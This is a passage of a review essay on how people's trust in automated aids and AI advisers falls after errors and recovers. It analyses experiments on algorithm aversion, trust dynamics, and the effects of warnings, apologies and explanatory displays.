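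Participants decided whether to fire in simulated combat. Some worked alone, and others could rely on advice from a machine that never erred. Correct decisions earned 0, 3 or 6 credit points, depending on the group. The paper's title refers to psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2).

Participants with the machine made fewer errors than those without it. They were also faster when they decided correctly, but slower when they decided wrongly. Cornelius interprets the quick, correct decisions as System 1 thinking, with people accepting the advice without much deliberation.

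The machine was always right, so every error meant going against its advice, and the slow errors may have taken longer because people needed time to overrule it. If so, these intent errors were not careless slips, because people thought longer before making them. Alternatively, the machine may have prevented most ordinary mistakes and left only those where the participant had a strong impression that it was wrong. People would naturally hesitate before acting on such an impression. A participant like this might also have doubted that the machine was infallible, which would make this an appraisal error.

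The number of credit points made no significant difference to any result. Dzindolet and colleagues had predicted that larger rewards would reduce disuse. This is one of the few attempts to vary the reward, and it does not support their prediction, although a few points of credit may be too small a reward to test it. If people refuse an aid because they want to succeed by their own efforts, a modest increase in the reward may have little effect.

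### What refusal says about trust

A refusal is evidence of distrust only if the person believes the aid is worse than the alternative. The refusals in the 2003 experiments therefore don't by themselves show how many students distrusted the aid.

The comparisons between conditions are better evidence of distrust than the overall refusal rates. Pride and a sense of fairness should be about equally common in groups formed at random. If students who saw the aid's errors refused it more often than students who didn't, a general wish to be paid for one's own work can't easily explain the difference. Seeing the errors must have had an effect, and the most obvious explanation is that it lowered the students' opinion of the aid.

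By the same reasoning, explaining the aid's errors can reduce disuse only so far. An explanation that persuaded every student of a superior aid's merits would raise b in the equation above to 100 percent, and disuse would then equal i. If 70 percent of the believers would refuse the aid anyway, disuse would be 70 percent even if trust were fully restored.

Other studies also find that trust and reliance are only loosely connected. Pharmer and colleagues report fairly low correlations between the two in both of their ship experiments. They describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected dependence.

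Perceived utality can account for much of the weakness of these correlations, so they don't prove that intent errors are common. Suppose people make no intent errors and rely on an aid strictly according to its perceived utility, meaning how far their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. If trust and self-confidence vary equally and independently from person to person, the correlation between trust and reliance will be 1/√2, or about 0.71. If trust and self-confidence have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it drops to 0.5. Imprecise rating scales would lower it further.

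A more direct method is to ask participants, just before they choose, whether they or the aid made fewer errors. A student who names the aid and then chooses her own answers has made an intent error, and one who wrongly names herself has made an appraisal error. The question might influence the choice, since it is awkward to say that the aid did better and then reject it, but researchers could measure this effect by asking only half of the participants.

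Knowing which error is more common would also help show when it is safe to discourage people from insisting on their own work. In the 2009 experiment, that insistence reduced misuse. It may also have protected some of the 2003 students who had an inferior aid and an explanation for its errors. Scenario training could remove that protection, so people who receive the training also need accurate error counts.

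## 2015 to 2026: how far trust falls after an error and whether it recovers

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) compared people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts with people who had not, to test whether seeing errors puts people off an aid. They called people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion".

In their first experiment, 361 participants acted as admissions officers. They used application data to predict how well business students had done relative to their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice round of 15 applicants, some participants saw the model's results, some saw their own, and some saw both. Others skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on the next ten applicants. They earned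 $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This also happened in two experiments on ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people made nearly twice as much error as the model, and in one where participants chose between the model and another participant. Seeing the human forecaster err did not significantly reduce how often participants chose the human.

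Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. These are the averages from the first experiment and from the larger airline experiment, which had 1,036 participants:

| Forecasts | Confidence in | Saw neither perform | Saw both perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | the model | 3.04 | 2.63 |
| Business students | themselves | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| Airline passengers | the model | 3.75 | 3.36 |
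| Airline passengers | themselves | 2.92 | 2.90 |

Confidence in the model fell by only about 0.4 of a point. In the airline experiment, people who had seen both the model and themselves forecast still had more confidence in the model. But a small loss of confidence can change many choices if people start out only slightly in favour of the model. Most of those who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before most people would choose it.

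Participants gave these ratings after choosing, and some may have rated the model lower to justify rejecting it. The ratings therefore support the claim that a loss of confidence caused the aversion less strongly than the choices do.

### Whether the reaction was excessive

The admissions model forecast poorly in absolute terms. Its forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than one in five came within 5 percentiles. Anyone who had expected a sophisticated, accurate model was right to think less of it after 15 applicants. Participants' own forecasts would have earned $1.38, but participants may never have expected to do well.

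Some participants also had reason to prefer their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, but in the first experiment only 61 of 90 did, according to the counts used in the statistical tests. The other 29 matched or beat the model in the practice round.

Dietvorst and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the people who had seen the model perform but had not seen it win. The remaining people who had seen the model were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was clear in three experiments, but in the smaller airline experiment it could easily have arisen by chance. This is fairly good evidence of overreaction, because people who have seen the model win have more reason to choose it than people who have seen nothing.

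The aversion also depended on how confident people were in their own forecasts. In another experiment, the researchers varied how close a forecast had to be to earn the bonus. With a wide margin of 20 percentiles, participants became more confident in themselves but not in the model, and fewer of them chose the model, as the perceived utility account predicts.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer another reason for the aversion. In seven experiments, they found that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. A participant with ten forecasts still to make might expect to improve while the model stayed the same. That assumption can't explain the refusals in the coupon experiments, where all the answers had been given before participants chose.

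### What replications found

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment to replicate the smaller one because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. They found the effect again with two and a half times as many people. In *An example data analysis*, Collins reanalyzes the original data, which can uncover mistakes in the analysis but can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

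The expected aversion did not appear in a test with new participants and a different measure. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked people to forecast a river's water level in ten rounds. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. Half were told that the adviser was an algorithm and half that it was a human expert, but both groups saw the same advice. The first piece of advice was very bad, and anyone who followed it lost 30 percent of their starting tokens, but all the later advice was good.

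The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| / |advice − first forecast|

Over the whole experiment, the 87 participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the expert's. A weight of 0.40 means that someone who first estimates 100 cm and is advised 150 moves 20 of the 50 centimetres, to 120. Straight after the bad advice, participants did not reduce their use of the algorithm more than their use of the expert, and over the later rounds their use of the algorithm grew more.

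This doesn't refute the earlier result. Participants could take a little advice at a time, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made their participants choose one forecaster for the whole task. They also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which made it easy to recognise the bad forecast as an exception. And with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest aversion. But it shows that people can come to use an algorithm more even after seeing it make a costly mistake at the start.

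### Trust after every trial

In the picture-recognition experiment of *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of the 40 trials, so the researchers could calculate the change each time:

trust adjustment = trust after this trial − trust after the previous trial

Participants answered before and after seeing the aid's recommendation, and then learned whether their final answer was correct. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, they could also tell whether the aid had been right.

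| Person alone | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

For example, a participant whose trust is 70 might recognise the picture and correctly keep her answer when the aid recommends the other one. Her trust would fall by 3.7, to 66.3. If the aid then agreed with her on three pictures she got right, her trust would rise by 1.2 each time, to 69.9. If it instead corrected two of her mistakes, her trust would rise by 1.9 each time, to 70.1.

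People gave the aid more credit for being right when their own first answer had been wrong. When the aid was wrong, their first answer made less difference. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people switched from a right answer to the aid's wrong one, and by 4.2 points when both had been wrong from the start, a marginally significant difference.

Trust fell least when people noticed the aid's error and overruled it. This fits poorly with the obvious-error account, under which trust should fall most when a person knows better than the aid. The consequences of an error also seem to have mattered, since people lost significantly more trust when they gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one than when they ignored the aid. However, the table combines confident answers with lucky guesses, so it can't isolate errors that were obvious.

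The averages also give a rough idea of how good an aid must be to gain trust. With 1.2 points for a success and 3.7 for a failure, trust holds steady at a reliability R where:

1.2 × R = 3.7 × (1 − R)

R is then about 76 percent. At the end of the 40 trials, average trust was 57 for an aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for one at 80 percent and 82 for one at 90 percent, which made roughly four errors in front of each person. Participants trusted the more reliable aids more, even though each failure lowered trust about as much as three successes raised it.

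### People who never trusted the aid

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, used a task much closer to the search for soldiers. Their 130 participants looked for a person in sets of four drone images while steering a drifting circle with a joystick. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" and was right between 62 and 70 percent of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

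The researchers described each person's trust with two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad:

expected trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds w<sub>s</sub> to α, and each failure adds w<sub>f</sub> to β. As α and β grow, a single event changes trust less.

Most participants, 91 of the 130, adjusted their trust roughly as this model predicts. Their starting totals averaged about 232 and 128, so their expected trust was 0.644 on a scale from 0 to 1. One failure added 1.88 to β and lowered expected trust to 0.640. Another 14 participants' trust fluctuated too much for the model to predict.

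The remaining 25, whom the researchers called disbelievers, had starting totals of about 72 and 335, which gives a trust of 0.18. For them, a success added 0.43 to the first total and a failure added 6.48 to the second. If these averages still held with a detector that was right 90 percent of the time, the disbelievers' trust would eventually settle at about 0.37, and that of the 91 others at about 0.91. Such a detector is well outside the range the experiment tested, but the comparison shows how most people could come to trust a detector while a minority who saw the same record did not.

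Much of the disbelievers' distrust seems to have existed before the task. They already had lower expectations than the other participants of how useful such systems would be, and they were less inclined to believe that automation performs almost perfectly. The most distrustful people thus had the lowest expectations, whereas the perfect automation schema would suggest that trust falls most among people with high expectations.

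They checked the images themselves on 78 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent for the main group. Their caution was understandable with such an unreliable detector, but it didn't make them significantly better at detecting people. It also left them less time for the joystick, so their total scores were lower.

### When the aid improves

Two experiments that Canadian researchers published in 2024 suggest that the order of an aid's successes and failures can affect where people's trust ends up, whereas in the model with two totals it makes no difference. Participants judged whether a pattern of coloured squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the split was 51 to 49. They saw an automated recommendation first and then the pattern for 1.2 seconds. They rated their trust every ten trials, and nobody told them which answers were correct.

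For one group, the aid's recommendations improved from 50 percent correct in the first block of 50 trials to 100 percent in the sixth, but trust declined over the session. For a second group, reliability fell from 100 to 50 percent, and trust began high and then declined after a delay. For a third group, in the second experiment, the aid improved from 70 percent correct at the start to 100 percent by the fourth block. Trust in this group rose for four blocks and then levelled off.

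The researchers concluded that people should start using an aid only once it is reasonably reliable. This advice is sensible, but the two groups with improving aids differed in more than starting reliability. The group that started at 50 percent met 75 errors in 300 trials and had a perfect aid for only the last 50. The group that started at 70 percent met 30 errors and had a perfect aid for the last 150. The first group's trust might have recovered with another 100 error-free trials.

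The aid's improvement was also hard to see without feedback. If a participant working alone would be wrong on a quarter of the patterns, the share of trials on which the aid agrees with her rises only from 50 to 75 percent as it goes from guessing to perfection. If she trusted her own judgment, she would still think the perfect aid was wrong on one pattern in four.

Changes in trust did not match changes in accuracy in either group. Participants whose aid started at 50 percent became more accurate as it improved, so they must have followed it at least some of the time while trusting it less. Those whose aid started at 70 percent trusted it more as it improved, but their accuracy stayed between 80 and 85 percent even in the last three blocks, when the aid was never wrong and every mistake meant going against a correct recommendation.

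### Whether people forgive a human adviser more easily

Rieger and colleagues tested the schema's central claim, that errors reduce trust more when they come from a machine. Participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with support they believed came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again.

People trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell when the support became imperfect and recovered when it became perfect again. Participants' behaviour and their estimates of reliability followed the same pattern. Participants forgave failures equally readily whichever of the three advisers made them. The researchers concluded that people have an *imperfect* automation schema.

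These results partly fit the older account. The Cameron students expected far fewer errors from the contrast detector than from a fellow student, who was presumably a novice at finding soldiers, and the X-ray participants also ranked the AI above the novice. Their preference for the expert is new, but the early experiments did not include an expert. The result on forgiveness is a more serious problem for the schema.

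Another visual search task gives the schema some support. Fifty students looked for mines in sonar images with advice from an automated system and from a supposed human teammate, each right about 70 percent of the time. Over three blocks, trust in the system fell, while trust in the teammate showed no significant change. This is only suggestive, since these results don't establish that the two changes differed. The students also had no feedback, so they were reacting to errors they believed they saw.

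In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what seemed to be another person, and found that participants often neglected advice from both. When two advisers disagree about a yes-or-no answer, one of them always agrees with the participant, so participants can feel outvoted only when both advisers disagree with them.

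### Recovery while the errors continue

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024) reports that trust recovered while a robot was still making errors, whereas in the X-ray task it recovered after the errors had stopped. Ten younger adults (median age 26) lay in a hospital bed while the robot wiped shaving cream off their leg. The robot worked properly in the first three trials and made three deliberate errors over the next six. In an error, it could stop too early, smear cream on the mattress or press its arm down on the person's leg.

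Ratings of the robot's reliability and competence fell after the second set of three trials and rose almost to their original level after the third. The same people also tried a robot that fed them with a spoon. It made three errors, such as dropping food on the person, on the same schedule, and their trust in it fell and stayed down.

The researchers say the cause of the recovery is unclear, but suggest that the bathing errors may have seemed less serious. People may also have grown used to the bathing robot, or decided that its errors did no lasting harm. With ten participants and so few errors, any of these is possible, and a return "to baseline" means only that the experiment detected no remaining difference.

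Nine older adults, with a median age of 83, used only the feeding robot and showed no significant change in trust. This may be because they missed the errors or judged the robot on something else, rather than because they forgave it. Only four reported noticing any errors, and most of their comments on whether they would use or buy the robot concerned other things, such as the value of human company.

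### Newer AI advisers and the timing of errors

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports an experiment on a newer visual detection task, spotting deepfakes. Participants received AI advice either while they were deciding or after an initial judgment. The advice improved detection, and its timing made no difference to performance. Participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed during the task according to how able they expected it to be.

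An experiment much like this one could have settled whether the order of answers mattered in the soldier-detection studies. The result is evidence against a large effect of order on accuracy. Order could still affect how often people follow advice, because those who see it first could follow more good advice and more bad advice and end up with the same score. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would choose to be paid based on the AI's answers.

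In a 2025 experiment, participants rated their trust in a language model and the reliability of each answer as it answered trivia questions. Trust dropped immediately after an error and then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings did. People could apparently accept that the latest answer was good and still be wary of the model.

Studies conflict on whether early or late errors reduce trust more. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research in which early errors reduced trust more than late ones, even when the AI was accurate afterwards. A 2025 conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance reports higher trustworthiness ratings after an early error than after a late one, but no significant difference in how closely people followed the advice. Freel (2025) points to a "recency bias", a tendency to give recent events more weight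 than earlier ones.

The conflict may come partly from when researchers ask participants to rate their trust. At the end of a session, a late error is still fresh, but an early one has had time to fade. Asking soon after each error would make the comparison fairer. If early errors still lowered trust more, first impressions would be the likely reason.

### When a few errors can cause lasting disuse

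The claim that a few errors cause lasting disuse does not hold as a general rule. The river forecasters came to rely more on an algorithm that had misled them in the first round, and the participants with the 90 percent aid in the picture task ended with high trust. Even where trust fell, the drop was often moderate.

The claim is more plausible when people can see an aid's failures but not its successes. The student from the earlier example makes 40 errors on 200 slides and has an aid that makes 20. Apply the changes from the picture task, 1.2 points up for a success and 3.7 down for a failure, to what she believes has happened:

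| What she knows | Successes | Failures | Net change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to every slide | 180 | 20 | +142 |
| Only her own answers, all of which she believes | 148 | 52 | −15 |

The gain of 142 would take her past the top of a 100-point scale, so in practice her trust would level off. The important result is that the same student, with the same aid and the same reaction to errors, ends up trusting it more with feedback and less without. Few people are as sure of themselves as she is in the second row, but the calculation shows that lasting distrust doesn't require an unusually strong reaction to machine errors.

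Difficulty matters for the same reason. Without feedback, people can catch an aid's errors on easy items but can't confirm its successes on hard ones. Feedback helps correct this, but Dietvorst and colleagues gave feedback after every practice forecast and people still turned away from the model. Trust can also grow without feedback, as it did for the colour aid that started at 70 percent.

These experiments may also make trust look easier to recover than it is. Participants could not turn off the aid's advice, so even those who distrusted it kept seeing it get things right. A soldier who has switched off his device no longer sees its correct advice, so his trust can stay as low as it was after the last error.

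## 2021 to 2026: explanations of errors tested on newer systems

An explanation might restore trust without a long run of correct advice, so it could work even for people who have stopped using an aid. Study 3 supports this for one detector and one kind of explanation. Later experiments used other systems and gave explanations at different times.

Researchers use "explanation" and "transparency" for at least three things. The first is a warning, given before people use an aid, about why or how often it may fail. The second is an account of why the aid has just failed. The third is a display of the basis for each piece of advice, right or wrong, as people receive it. Warnings and accounts mainly change how people interpret an error, while a display may let them catch the error before they act on it.

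### Warnings before an error

Warnings most closely resemble what students in Study 3 probably received. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) describes two earlier experiments with warnings. In one, telling people beforehand how likely an automated car was to malfunction prevented the temporary loss of trust that a malfunction otherwise caused. In the other, people judged a robot less harshly after a mishap if researchers had told them that the task was difficult for it.

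Both results agree with Study 3. They suggest that people may not need to know the cause of an error to forgive it, since a probability of malfunction doesn't explain why an error happened. But the results don't show whether people would have forgiven a much worse car or robot as readily.

In Kox and colleagues' own experiment, participants watched videos of someone searching two abandoned houses with the help of a small drone. In each house, the drone gave a correct warning on the first floor, missed a thief or a smoking bomb on the second, and gave a last piece of advice on the third. Its messages included a figure, such as "70% certainty", in one house but not the other.

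Among 64 civilians, the figures made almost no difference to trust before the error. Afterwards, trust in the drone that gave the figures was 0.43 points higher on a six-point scale, and it was still 0.35 points higher at the end. The 65 military participants trusted the drone with the figures slightly more overall, but the figures did not significantly reduce their loss of trust after the error.

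The civilians had good reason to be lenient. The drone's certainty was 80 percent for the first piece of advice and 70 percent for the second. If those figures were accurate and the errors independent, the chance of at least one error by the second floor was:

1 − (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.44

However, the experimenters had scripted the figures, and participants couldn't check them. Both drones also made the same single error, so the experiment shows that stating uncertainty protects trust, but it doesn't show that it helps people tell a good drone from a bad one.

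A driving experiment that Kox and colleagues describe comes closer to showing calibration. Drivers who had information about an automated car's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks than drivers who didn't, but they also took over faster when they needed to. They seem to have relied on the car more when it was safer to do so.

### Accounts after an error

An explanation given after an error has to change a person's mind about something they have already seen. In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert write that it is largely unknown whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises repair trust in robots as they do between people, mainly because the research is so scattered.

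*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) separated explanation from apology. Its 66 participants, mostly students at the University of Twente, played a game in which they walked back to a base camp with little ammunition. An artificial teammate, secretly controlled by an experimenter in the next room, advised them three times. It correctly told them to take shelter, then wrongly reported that there were no enemies, and they had to fight one.

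All the participants then heard a message that the advice had been wrong. For some, the message added that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which had misled the agent's classification. Some heard "I am really sorry", some heard both additions, and some heard neither. Average trust on a seven-point scale had fallen from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error, and it rose to 4.44 after the message and a third piece of advice. The last column below gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change as large as the one in each group:

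| Addition to the message | Participants | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0.20 |
| Explanation | 18 | 0.14 |
| Regret | 16 | 0.06 |
| Explanation and regret | 18 | below 0.001 |

The explanation alone did not produce a significant recovery in trust. Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial and that adding an explanation strengthened its effect.

That conclusion is doubtful because the groups already differed before they heard these messages. The group that would hear both additions had lost significantly more trust than the groups that would hear only one. It therefore had more room to recover, and people who give unusually low ratings tend to give more typical ones the next time anyway. The researchers acknowledge that even after its large recovery, this group ended with less trust than the group that heard neither addition.

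The messages also made no significant difference to how likely participants said they were to follow the third piece of advice. Average willingness fell from 6.09 before the error to 4.43 after the message. The size of this fall is uncertain because the paper describes a six-point scale, on which an average of 6.09 would be impossible. Trust recovered without a similar recovery in willingness to take advice. In Study 3, however, the explanation increased both trust and reliance.

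In the house search, half of the participants heard an apology that gave a cause, such as a faulty signal from an infrared camera, and expressed regret. The other half heard no apology. Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points with the apology and by 0.34 without it. For the military participants, the apology made no significant difference. The civilian result doesn't show that the explanation itself helped, because it always came with an expression of regret.

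Some military participants said that people in their work would say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry", which may be why the apology had so little effect on them. But the experiment doesn't establish that soldiers and civilians differ, because an effect of about the same size in both groups can be statistically significant in one and not in the other.

The two experiments also did not compare a good agent with a bad one. Each agent gave three pieces of advice, one of them wrong, and that record is too short to show whether its advice deserved trust.

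The content of an explanation may matter as much as its timing. A person who hears that a camera was faulty may wonder whether it still is. In interviews after the 2021 game, some participants said the explanation had reassured them, while others became suspicious of a system that seemed to be working near the limit of its abilities. But *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Lyons and others in which a robot's unexpected behaviour reduced trust less when the robot explained its decisions.

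### The data behind a snowfall forecast

In a master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) tested displays with better and worse aids. Students had to advise a school to close if at least six inches of snow would fall. Each student saw ten forecasts from each of two fictional services. One gave only a forecast, and the other also showed raw data, with symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure and a map of the storm and wind.

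Following the forecasts would lead to the right decision 70 percent of the time for some students and 90 percent for others. After each decision, students learned how much snow had fallen, but nobody told them how reliable the services were or why their forecasts were sometimes wrong.

In the first experiment, with 208 students, the raw data agreed with the forecast even when the forecast was wrong, which represented errors that arise because the weather is hard to predict. In the second, with 163 students, the raw data matched the snow that actually fell, so the errors represented miscalculations. A student who could read the data might notice that a wrong forecast didn't fit it.

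The thesis's estimates of trust at the end of each set of ten forecasts, on a six-point scale, show how much more students trusted the better aid:

| What the raw data matched | Gap without raw data | Gap with raw data |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| The actual snowfall | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The increase in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the decrease in the second was significant. In that experiment, seeing the raw data raised students' trust in the 70 percent aid by 0.45 points and barely changed their trust in the 90 percent aid, so they distinguished less between the two.

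Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether a fuller display changes the effect of reliability on trust. According to Short, Gegoff and colleagues (2024) found that it weakened the effect, while Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) found that it strengthened it. Two other experiments found neither.

A smaller gap in trust may be reasonable. If a display helps people see when a poor aid is wrong, that aid becomes more useful and may deserve more trust. In Gegoff's experiment, the fuller display improved accuracy. It also reduced disuse of the aid that was right 65 percent of the time, but not of the one that was right 90 percent of the time. Whether the extra trust was justified depends on whether students made better decisions.

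### Whether the raw data improved decisions

When there are only two possible decisions, rejecting a wrong forecast always gives the right one, so:

student's accuracy = aid's accuracy + wrong forecasts rejected − right forecasts rejected

In the second experiment, students followed the 70 percent accurate aid about 82 percent of the time, and their accuracy was not significantly different from the aid's. If their accuracy was exactly 70 percent, then in every 100 forecasts they rejected about 9 of the 30 wrong ones and about 9 of the 70 right ones, so rejecting forecasts did not make them more accurate than the aid.

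The raw data led students to overrule this aid more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Short attributes this to ambiguous symbols, which students sometimes misread. Students also didn't know how many inches of snow the symbols represented.

Short describes students as much more dependent on the 70 percent aid than they should have been, because they followed it more than 70 percent of the time. That standard is wrong for someone who can't tell which forecasts are bad. Such a person would be right 70 percent of the time by always following the aid. By following it on a random 70 percent of occasions, they would be right less often:

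(0.70 × 0.70) + (0.30 × 0.30) = 0.58

In the first experiment, students were significantly less accurate with the raw data than without them. This was unusual, since a 2022 review that Short cites had found no study in which transparency significantly reduced accuracy. One explanation is that the data lent support to wrong forecasts. Another is that students saw different forecasts with and without the data.

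Students were least likely to follow a forecast that was close to six inches, where a small change would reverse the decision. Suppose a student rejects every forecast of exactly six inches and follows all the others. Applied to the forecasts listed in the thesis, this habit gives:

| Aid | Raw data | Forecasts of exactly six inches | Student's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | No | One right, one wrong | 9 |
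| 90 percent | Yes | Two right | 7 |
| 70 percent | No | One wrong | 8 |
| 70 percent | Yes | One right, one wrong | 7 |

This student never looks at the raw data but still does worse in both sets that include it. Few students can have followed the rule so strictly, but a weaker tendency to follow it could explain some or all of the loss of accuracy.

If the second experiment used the same forecasts, as its description suggests, the raw data was at a disadvantage there too. In that case, data that exposed the errors may have helped students a little, since they were about equally accurate with and without it. Showing the same forecasts to one group of students with the data and to another without it would settle this.

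Students liked having the raw data, whether or not it helped their decisions. In the first experiment, 78 percent preferred the service with raw data, and 55 percent thought it was more accurate, although the two services were equally reliable. A designer who relied on users' opinions would conclude that the display had worked.

### A display for Army pilots

A study by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory used more experienced participants but is less relevant to errors. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators perform four simulated cockpit tasks at once, including following a target and managing fuel. Automation could take over any task when estimated workload became too high.

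In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act, while in the other half pilots saw only the switches. The researchers also varied whether the automation suggested taking over a task or did so without the pilot's approval. They measured trust with a questionnaire, the use of the automation, and the time pilots spent watching tasks it was handling.

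The panel made no significant difference to trust, although with 24 pilots the study could have missed a moderate effect. Pilots trusted the automation significantly more when they could decide whether to hand over a task. The automation performed at about the same level throughout, so the study can't show whether the panel helped pilots distinguish good automation from bad. The panel also showed why the automation took over a task, rather than why it then performed the task badly. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the explanation in Study 3.

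The researchers conclude that the panel raised pilots' workload and weakened their awareness of the situation, so they advise designers to hide such panels by default. Some of the averages in their report suggest the opposite. Multitasking efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 in the two conditions with the panel, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 without it. Pilots' scores for anticipating events were 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel, compared with 0.21 and 0.36 without it. Pilots did understand the current situation better without the panel, as the researchers state, but the other conclusions need checking before designers rely on them.

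### Relying on right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Some recent experiments instead compared how much people relied on a single AI when it was right and when it was wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) made this comparison before and after adding different kinds of support to an AI's suggestions. People found detailed reasoning helpful, but it did not immediately change how much they relied on the AI. When they could see how confident the AI was, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

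Practice could explain part of a before-and-after difference, but people who received detailed reasoning had practice too. The more likely reason is that people can tell from a confidence figure which suggestions to doubt, as they did in the message-sorting experiment by Kulesza and others. Detailed reasoning helps them do this only if the reasons for a wrong answer look worse than those for a right one.

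*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from AI. It found that the features of an explanation that led people to trust an answer differed from those that predicted it was correct. The teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped them. When they started with the right answer, the AI misled them 1.7 percent of the time.

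Agreement had a much larger influence. Each team had two AIs, and when one of them confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed help rose to 64.5 percent. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, they misled more than 10 percent of teams that had started with the right answer. Treating agreement as evidence is sensible, but it fails when two advisers, or an adviser and a team, make the same mistake.

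*Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that explanations in ordinary language can cause overreliance because people accept a plausible account without examining it. The paper proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, and predicts that this will reduce underreliance without an equal increase in overreliance.

This would at least avoid persuading people who already trust the AI too much, but it could still persuade people who rightly distrust an inferior aid to trust it.
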